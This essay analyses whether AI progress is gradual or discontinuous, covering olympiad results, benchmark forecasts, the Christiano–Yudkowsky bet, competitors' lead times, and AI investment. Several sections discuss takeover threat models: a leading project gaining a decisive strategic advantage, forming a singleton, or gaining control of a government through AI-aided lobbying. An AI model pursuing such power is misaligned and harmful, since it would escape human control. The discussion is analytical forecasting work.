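Even if no single problem was beyond earlier models, solving all five in one sitting was an achievement. Each model submitted one solution per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved. A model with an independent 50% chance on each problem would solve all five only 3% of the time. For an even chance of solving all five, it would need about an 87% chance on each. Epoch accepts that the medals were evidence of greater reliability, but treats this as less important than a new ability. For coding agents, however, greater reliability was enough to turn an occasionally useful tool into one that programmers used routinely.

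The models also wrote proofs that no computer could readily check. Until then, reinforcement learning had worked best on answers that a program could check, such as the whole-number answers on the AIME. OpenAI's researchers said they had developed new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks. If those techniques worked outside mathematics, they would matter much more than an extra seven points at the Olympiad. But experts agree closely on what makes a proof valid, and mathematicians can in principle translate any proof into Lean. Success with proofs is therefore weak evidence that the same training would work for running a business or choosing a research project, where experts may disagree for years about whether someone did well.

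Part of the result also surprised Epoch. Before the contest, it had given only a 5% chance that a language model would either solve the third or sixth problem or show real creativity. Models solved the third. That problem was unusually easy for its position, which explains some of the surprise, but both experimental models also solved the first problem, which no released model that *MathArena* tested had solved. Epoch suspects that the experimental models had more time to find an algebraic route.

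Epoch's argument also makes the medals poor evidence for gradual progress. If the 2025 problems could not distinguish a limit of 25 from a limit of 45, they could not have revealed a large jump between those levels. People who expected a jump would have predicted the same 35 points as people who expected a small step, so the result should hardly change how likely either view seems.

### From the 2026 olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

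A year later the olympiad had stopped being a useful test of the best models. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and RedNote announced perfect scores in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. RedNote said its model had worked within a time limit and without human help, and that the organisers had graded its proofs. An investor who gave the same problems to four other models reported that each scored the full 42 points. According to Chen, RedNote's winning model was the lightest in its family, so full marks no longer required one of a company's largest models.

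Research mathematics still looked harder. In June 2026 the best AI model scored six out of ten on First Proof, a set of research-level problems it could not have seen before. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) concluded that AI still fell short of top mathematicians.

Five months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Christiano and Yudkowsky had exchanged odds on this conjecture in 2021. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines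 of Lean, a return to formal checking, this time for a proof found with a general model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain computations can be. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

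None of this refutes Epoch's claim that the 2025 problems could not show whether the models had new abilities, since Epoch allowed that they might. The perfect scores of 2026, and even more the later proofs, do count against reading the failure on the sixth problem as a sign that language models would remain limited to routine arguments. In hindsight, they also make the switch to general models look more important than the medals, although neither company has published enough to show whether the techniques behind the 2025 results led to the later ones.

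It is also unclear from the proofs whether mathematical ability jumped during 2026. A famous conjecture is either proved or not, so steady progress can produce a sudden result, as with the first non-stop Atlantic flight in Grace's survey. Claude may have become much better at mathematics between June and November, or it may have improved steadily until it could solve this particular problem with Alpöge guiding the approach.

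## Faster than forecast, or discontinuous?

AI progress has surprised most people who made numerical forecasts of it. But a forecast can miss badly while the technology stays exactly on trend, and such a miss is easy to mistake for a discontinuity. The forecaster may have assumed the wrong rate, had no earlier scores to extend, or given so narrow a range that an ordinary result fell outside it. To find a discontinuity, one has to compare the result with the earlier trend rather than with the forecast.

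### Splitting a miss in two

Given enough earlier scores to draw a trend, one can split a forecaster's error into two parts:

**result − forecast = (trend − forecast) + (result − trend)**

The left-hand bracket is the forecaster's error about a trend that already existed, so only the right-hand bracket can contain a discontinuity.

Timing also helps when results arrive over several years. Suppose a forecaster expects two measures to gain 5 points a year each.

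| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for both | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Measure A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Measure B | 5 | 10 | 35 | 40 |

Both measures end 20 points above the forecast. If A had been gaining 10 points a year all along, its whole miss is a rate error. If B had been gaining 5, the forecast was right about its gain in every year except the third, when B moved four years ahead of its trend. The *pace* is each year's actual gain divided by the predicted gain. It is 2 every year for A, and 1, 1, 5 and 1 for B. A steady pace above or below 1 suggests a wrong rate, and a single spike suggests a level shift. If the pace rises and stays up, the slope may have changed, as Epoch's index suggests it did in 2024.

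Without earlier scores the test fails, because an analyst has to guess the trend just as the forecaster did.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt's group had built one of the four, MATH, from competition problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and at least one person had told the group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

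The later results in the table come from Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), and from Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

| Date | Forecast made in August 2021 | Best score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8%, already by January 2025 |

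Steinhardt had thought these forecasts aggressive, yet models almost reached the figure forecast for 2025 three years early. The pace was 7.5 in the first year and 2.3 in the second, so this miss looks more like the one on measure B than the one on measure A. A single model, Minerva, took the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google released it on the day the 2022 forecasts came due. If the contest had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

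Minerva was a large step on this test, but we can't meaningfully convert that step into years of progress. MATH was new, researchers had tried few models on it, and the previous yearly rate was so close to zero that dividing by it gives an enormous number. The percentage scale explains only part of the step. On an S-shaped curve like the one Epoch uses, going from 7% to 50% still takes about three times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 70%. A gradualist could answer that hardly anyone had worked on the problem before Google trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text.

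The next year's gain was more ordinary. OpenAI researchers set the 2023 record with a version of GPT-4, an improvement of about 18 points, and Steinhardt attributed less than half of the gain to any single change. He guessed that 8 points came from training on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, 5 from a larger model, 4 from a better balance between model size and data, and 2 from more data. He subtracted a point because the model had less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva.

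Forecasts also improved once there was a trend to extend. In July 2022 Steinhardt published predictions for June 2023. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. He underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from secondary school to postgraduate level, where GPT-4's 86.4% fell at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

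Hypermind's forecasters did worse. In mid-2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%. GPT-4's score fell far outside their range. For the 2021 forecasts, Hypermind's software was partly to blame, because it limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions. Wider ranges would have made some of the results less surprising, even though the scores would have been the same.

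The contest's other two benchmarks attracted less attention. By June 2022, models were 2 points ahead of the forecast at recognising actions in videos and 4 points behind it at classifying images altered to fool them.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records of prediction. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to AI developments that later occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

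| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, especially the superforecasters. At first, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that any model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, which came out around the time of their first forecasts. They raised their estimates later in the tournament, but not enough.

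Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend. Progress can therefore outpace experts' forecasts while staying on trend. The comparison is only weak evidence about AI, though, because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving subjects such as nuclear weapons and energy.

The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. They had expected fast growth that did not happen, so the 32-fold error is not evidence of a sudden collapse in carbon capture. Likewise, underestimates of AI progress do not by themselves show a sudden jump until someone has checked them against a trend.

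### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later forecasts have been both too high and too low. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI and expecting rapid progress, predicted the year's best scores on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The table also shows the pace of progress, measured from the scores after o3's first results where those were available.

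| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

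The forecasters did best on FrontierMath, where o3 alone had just raised the record from 2% to 24%. As with MATH, scores jumped from near the bottom of the scale before a year of progress that people could predict. On Cybench, some forecasters who explained their predictions had not extended the existing trend, and some thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on hacking, but neither mistake was related to a jump in ability.

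AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. The forecasters could correct this error by rescaling the calendar, which would not have worked for a break that nobody had foreseen. The scenario's takeoff ran from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then moved the takeoff later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

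The measured pace also depends on which version of a forecast is used for comparison. On METR's 80% time horizon, progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the scenario's own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve its forecasters published, which contained an error.

Experts surveyed in spring 2026 erred in the other direction, underestimating the pace of progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the longest 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April, and that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

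That looks like eight months of progress in under three weeks, but the forecast was slow from the start:

**log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.2 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7 months**

That was METR's long-run rate for the 50% horizon. With the four-month doubling time seen since 2024, the 80% horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by December. Mythos Preview's score was one doubling above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the newer rate. The experts' forecasts were therefore off mostly because they assumed too slow a rate, although the model may also have arrived somewhat early.

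In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra chose ten tasks, five that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported in August that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted. Models had finished a Pokémon game and, in July, solved the hardest olympiad problem, but they were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Mathematics was the furthest ahead of schedule, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule. Cotra points out that the tasks had to be easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

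Some forecasts concern a single event rather than a rate of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A year later, Alpöge found a proof of it with Claude, and the Lean community certified it. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, so the early date is a surprise. It is evidence that the experts expected too little, but a single date can't show whether they underestimated the rate of progress or missed a jump.

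### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on olympiad gold also concerned a single event. In November 2021, Christiano gave AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. He put the chance of gold by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano then looked up past problems and medal thresholds, found that solving four of the six problems had earned gold more often than he remembered, and raised his own estimate to 8%.

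Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives the final terms. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest won gold under the contestants' time limits at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. A silver or bronze would not count, because Christiano thought those much more likely, at perhaps 20%. Separately, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, but Yudkowsky gave no figure.

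Christiano chose the hardest problem by a rule fixed in advance. It was problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it was problem 3. The exception mattered in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6. That problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed to solve. (It had also taken far longer than the contest allows.)

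The two gold-medal scores of July 2025 settled the main question. When OpenAI announced its result, a reader commented that the score did not yet meet the bet's standards but looked close to a win for Yudkowsky, and a prediction market on the question rose to 93%. A later commenter reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

The odds give a likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour:

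**0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, or one bit**

A *bit* is a doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio of their probabilities would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, or an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more than Christiano because both men thought gold unlikely. Both did well compared with the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave 2.3%. Christiano's 8% was about three and a half times that figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times.

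Taken literally, one bit means that someone who had trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasts twice the weight. Christiano originally put this in the post but moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question. He agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

Christiano also said beforehand how a win for Yudkowsky would affect his own views. He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. In odds, that is a move from 3:7 to 1:1:

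**(0.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (0.3 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 2.3**

He therefore treated gold as about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it was not. Given his overall 8% chance of gold, that implies about a 13% chance with a hard takeoff coming and 6% otherwise. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that takeoff depended more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling. It would also raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, doubling the odds.

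He added that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. If the evidence is half as strong, for example, his 30% rises to about 40% instead of 50%.

### What Christiano said the bet would not test

The same post lists issues on which the result would provide little evidence. It would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, because both men were optimistic about similar methods of theorem proving. It would not test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also would not test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving, or whether valuable areas attract heavy investment before takeoff, since theorem proving had little economic value. Christiano thought many other questions would test these things, but the two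 men had not found one on which they disagreed.

He wrote the list more than three years before the result, so nobody can dismiss it as an excuse. But one of its defences, that theorem proving was a neglected field, fits AlphaProof much better than it fits the two 2025 winners. Both were general language models, built by two of the richest laboratories in the most crowded part of AI.

Even so, the gold medals do not show a discontinuity in a crowded field. AI had won silver the year before, one point short of gold, and the prediction market's probability of gold by the end of 2025 was 69% after that result. The gold medals were therefore surprising mostly compared with what people believed in 2021. If there was a sudden jump in olympiad mathematics, the best candidate is AlphaProof's 2024 result on narrow measures such as miniF2F, which did not count in Yudkowsky's favor under the terms of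 the bet.

Luck with the problems also helped. Christiano had worried in 2022 that, with four attempts, AI would probably get one fairly easy set of problems. A reader who had served on the jury of another advanced contest pointed to the 2015 olympiad, where a specialised program might have scored 35 points while still far from able to solve problem 6. In 2025 the models also scored 35, on a paper with five manageable problems and one very hard one. They benefited from the same unevenness, though they were not the kind of specialised program the reader had in mind.

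The hardest problem was a better test of Christiano's belief that machines would fail on the most difficult and least routine problems. Under the bet's rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was problem 6, a combinatorics problem about covering a grid with tiles, and neither winning model solved it. Christiano was right, but he gains little credit because almost everyone expected the same. Even if Yudkowsky had put the chance of a solution at 12%, three times Christiano's figure, the failure would have been only an eighth of a bit of evidence in Christiano's favor. Several AI systems solved the hardest problem at the next olympiad, seven months after the bet's deadline.

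## How long first movers stayed ahead

Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached olympiad gold in the same month, and a year later several companies had perfect scores. How closely competitors follow a leader matters to the takeoff dispute because it affects who ends up with power. A sudden jump could leave one project without serious rivals, whereas gradual progress should keep rivals close enough to hold the leader in check.

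A lead is dangerous when it is large enough to let the leader take over the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. According to a reader's notes on his book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 5* (2020), a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other would have such an advantage. It might then have time to stop its rivals and establish a *singleton*, a single power that nobody can challenge. But the leader might be too cautious or too scrupulous to use the advantage.

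### Could a gradual takeoff still have a winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined AI as an industrial revolution 10 to 100 times as fast as the first. He thought a 30-year lead in technology was not enough to conquer the world for much of history, but probably has been since the Industrial Revolution. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as technology speeds up, it would be three years at ten times the pace and about four months at a hundred times. Technology companies often have leads of that size. One of them might therefore enter a gradual takeoff with a large enough lead, and would only have to keep it for a few years.

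Kokotajlo thought a company could stay ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Countries failed to keep theirs secret during the Industrial Revolution, but spies then had whole economies to steal from and decades to do it. The leading company would also find it easier to attract talent and investment, and could lobby for rules that held competitors back.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead counted in time. If a company has 12 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 12 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If public research then speeds up so that everyone gains 120 ideas a year, the same 12 secrets put the company only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 120 secrets.

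Kokotajlo compared the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays the same. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If it provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks. The more a takeoff depends on shared progress, the harder it is for one project to keep its lead.

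He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism aided by its technology.

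### From a year to a few months

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then was 98 days, by o1. The median lead among the 17 models that led after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

These figures understate companies' leads, because a model's lead also ends when its own developer beats it. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1. The *lead time* that matters to the takeoff dispute is how long a competitor takes to catch up. The table shows this for seven OpenAI models, based on scores Epoch AI published in September 2026.

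| Model | Release | First competitor to match its score | Lead time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 12 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

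Since 2024, first movers have typically stayed ahead for three or four months. The exceptions depend on tiny differences in score. xAI released Grok 4 less than three months after o3 came out, and it came within 0.2 points of o3. In an earlier version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. After Epoch recalculated the scores, Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8 points.

A company can also stay in first place for a long time without getting far ahead. From September 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI had the top released model on all but 39 of 635 days, even though competitors were usually a few months behind. RAND, a research organisation, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for a lead that grows because better AI brings in more business, which pays for better AI. OpenAI had the best opportunity to build one, but its lead did not grow. Anthropic took first place in June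 2026, and by November the two companies' best models were roughly level.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Chinese developers trail the leading American companies by more than those companies trail one another. Every model that has set a record on the index since 2023 is American. Between 2023 and late 2025, the best Chinese model was on average seven months behind, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them, so estimates for Chinese and open-weight models largely describe the same systems.

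The size of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months, or 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, but the four-month figure is lower because Epoch counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of resampled scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months.

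Models improve in separate releases, so a new model rarely has exactly the same score as an old one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate how far behind a follower is. An analyst can compare the follower with the frontier model just above it, the one just below it, or a line fitted through them all, which scaling01 prefers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. It was 4.4 months behind when measured against the model above, 5.3 against the model below and 5.1 against the fitted reasoning trend.

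The choice of test makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers of open models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Epoch's index shows a similar gap, with the model scoring just below GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old.

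Estimates from later in 2026 mostly fall within the same range. In August, the British government's AI institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September estimate of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photos and an October estimate of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a possible lag of up to nine months.

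A lead of several months can look trivial when it is expressed as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Kimi K3's index score was also about 3% below the American record, but that 3% represented four or five months of work. A model can also be close overall and far behind in one field. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in tests of cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. For anyone worried about a decisive advantage, abilities like these are more relevant than an average over many tests.

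### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead in time can shrink while the lead in ability shrinks much less, or even grows. If a follower takes the same path as the leader but later,

**lead in ability = lead time × rate of progress**

First movers' lead time fell by three-quarters, from about 12 months for GPT-4 to three months later on, but their lead in ability fell by only about two-fifths because the index was rising faster. GPT-4's lead was equal to 6 points, as the index was then rising by 6 points a year. At the later rate of 14 points a year, a three-month lead was equal to 3.5 points.

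These figures are about right, although real followers move less smoothly than this. In August 2023, five months after GPT-4 came out, its closest competitor on the index was 5 points behind. A month after o1's release, DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points behind it, and by late February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within a point of o1.

The table shows what each lead would amount to if progress became ten times as fast as the recent trend, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research.

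| Points gained per year | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 14 | 3.5 | 8 | 14 |
| 140 | 35 | 82 | 140 |

At 140 points a year, a three-month lead would be worth 35 points, almost the whole gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The leader would be about as far ahead of its nearest competitor as a 2026 model is ahead of a 2023 one, even though the frontier had never jumped above its trend.

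The 35-point gap depends on the lead still being three months long after progress speeds up. That would happen if the leader used its own AI to speed up its research and the follower could do the same only three months later. During those three months the leader would gain 35 points and the follower 3.5, which would widen an initial gap of 3.5 points to 35.

If the leader and the follower sped up at the same moment, because the new methods were public or they could buy the same AI, the gap would remain at 3.5 points, and the follower would cover that distance in nine days. This calculation illustrates Kokotajlo's correction. The leader's advantage depends on how much of the acceleration it can keep to itself, and past lead times are only indirect evidence of that.

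### What the released models leave out

Measuring a lead from release dates can understate it. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after releasing o1, but did not release o3 until April. Counting o3's lead from its announcement shortens o1's lead from 98 days to three and lengthens the time competitors took to match o3 from seven months to 11. The model OpenAI announced may not have been identical to the one it released, so 11 months is an upper estimate.

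The comparison omits some models, and following only released ones would have missed some of the strongest systems of 2026. Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as "Unreleased", with no index score. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also has no score, and no Mythos model is among the index's record-setters, although METR estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at twice the previous record. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published.

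It is less clear that these cases hid a large lead over competitors. One outside conversion to Epoch's scale put Claude Mythos roughly on trend. Competitors also have unreleased models, so the gap between two companies' best internal systems could be larger or smaller than the gap between their products. Secrecy therefore makes the public lead times less reliable, but it is unclear whether they are too long or too short.

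Followers may also be close partly because the leaders sell access to their models. A developer can *distil* a stronger model by training a weaker one to imitate its answers. A joint report on Chinese AI from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The report argues for penalties against the practice, so it is not a neutral estimate of how much distillation contributes. But if distillation contributes a lot, the lag of four to ten months depends partly on the leaders' willingness to sell access. If a company kept its best model for its own research, imitators would have only older models to copy.

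A company with more computing power could also pull ahead of a rival whose models are equally good. If both used their models to do AI research, the one with enough chips to run ten times as many copies could progress faster. The index would not show this advantage at first, because it scores a model's answers and doesn't count how many copies its developer can run.

So far, extra computing power has not produced a lasting lead in scores. Epoch's speculative estimates suggest that Grok 4 took over seven times as much computation to train as GPT-5, yet it scored 3 points lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the computation, though more than eight months later. Chips would matter more once AI did most of the research, because the number of researchers would then depend on the number of chips.

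### From today's leads to a decisive one

Short leads are strong evidence that no company's released models gave it a decisive strategic advantage between 2023 and 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens later. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until late in the process, and that would include competition among companies a few months apart. If the important jump comes from a new method that one project discovers, the time Google took to match o1 is little evidence of how long others would take to match that project.

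The record is stronger evidence against Kokotajlo's original argument, which requires an existing lead to last through a gradual takeoff. He thought the leader would have to be about three years ahead if takeoff ran at ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, and not even GPT-4's developer was close to that. At a hundred times the pace, a lead of about four months would be enough, and the leading companies already have leads of roughly that length. But they would have to keep those leads until progress became that fast, while shared advances kept shortening them.

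Even with a 35-point lead, a company would have only three months to turn better research into control over weapons, money or a government, and rivals and officials could see at least part of what was happening. The index does not measure how long that would take. The United States would have more time if its seven-month average lead over China persisted, and it already has an army. The evidence against a decisive advantage is therefore weaker for the United States than for any one American company.

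## Predictions about investment and the economy

Christiano predicted heavy spending on AI and faster economic growth before the most powerful systems arrived. By late 2026, spending on AI was heavy, but economic growth had not sped up.

### Spending and revenue

In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone spent about $410 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) projects a further rise. Some of that money has nothing to do with AI, and Christiano was counting research, not data centres that serve customers, but definitions alone can't explain so wide a gap. Spending rose in the way he expected. He had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if it jumped from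 $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, and the projected rise from 2025 to 2026 is 77%.

The sum is only about 0.6% of world output. Christiano thought in 2021 that a fast takeoff, if it happened, would most likely come while investment in AI research was still below 1% of the economy. Investment has grown as a gradualist would expect, but it is still too low to make a fast takeoff surprising.

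AI revenue grew faster than gradualists forecast. One of them guessed in 2023 that large general-purpose models would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion two or three years later. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was reportedly approaching $45 billion by early May 2026, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026). The essay puts revenue growth in 2025 at 200 to 300% for OpenAI and around 800% for Anthropic. Anthropic then tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026 and grew it by another 50% in about a month.

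That looks like a break in the trend, though a small one when measured in years. At the 2025 growth rate of 800%, or ninefold a year, Anthropic's revenue would have tripled in six months, but it tripled in three. Counting the following month, the company was about four months ahead of its earlier pace.

Christiano's forecast for coding tools was much too low. The revenue he predicted for OpenAI's Codex would be at most $320 million a year even after doubling annually for five years. Anthropic's coding revenue would exceed that even if it were only 1% of the company's total revenue.

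### Greenblatt's two to one

Gradualists had predicted massive investment in AI, and it happened. Greenblatt argued in 2025 that this investment favours a slower takeoff by about 2 to 1 over an especially abrupt one, in which a small team with little computing power takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks. People who expect something like that had made almost no prediction about investment, and Yudkowsky had expected AI to have little economic effect before the end of the world.

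A view can become less probable this way even if nothing contradicts it. Suppose gradualists were nearly certain of massive investment, while someone who expected a sudden takeoff had no opinion and gave it a 50% chance. Massive investment would then favor the gradual view by a likelihood ratio of about 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Greenblatt did not think this should change many minds. Someone who had given the sudden view a 50% chance should lower it to 33%, but someone who had given it 90% should lower it only to 82%.

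The gradualist who made the 2023 revenue estimate had tried to calculate such a ratio in an exchange with Byrnes. The calculation assumes that people who expect a sudden takeoff think AI revenue will stop somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before takeoff, with every tenfold step equally likely. There are six such steps. Gradualists expect revenue to pass all of them, so

**likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the steps already passed)**

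| Yearly AI revenue | Steps passed, out of six | Ratio in favour of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 3 | 2 |
| $45 billion | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| $100 billion | 4 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5 | 6 |

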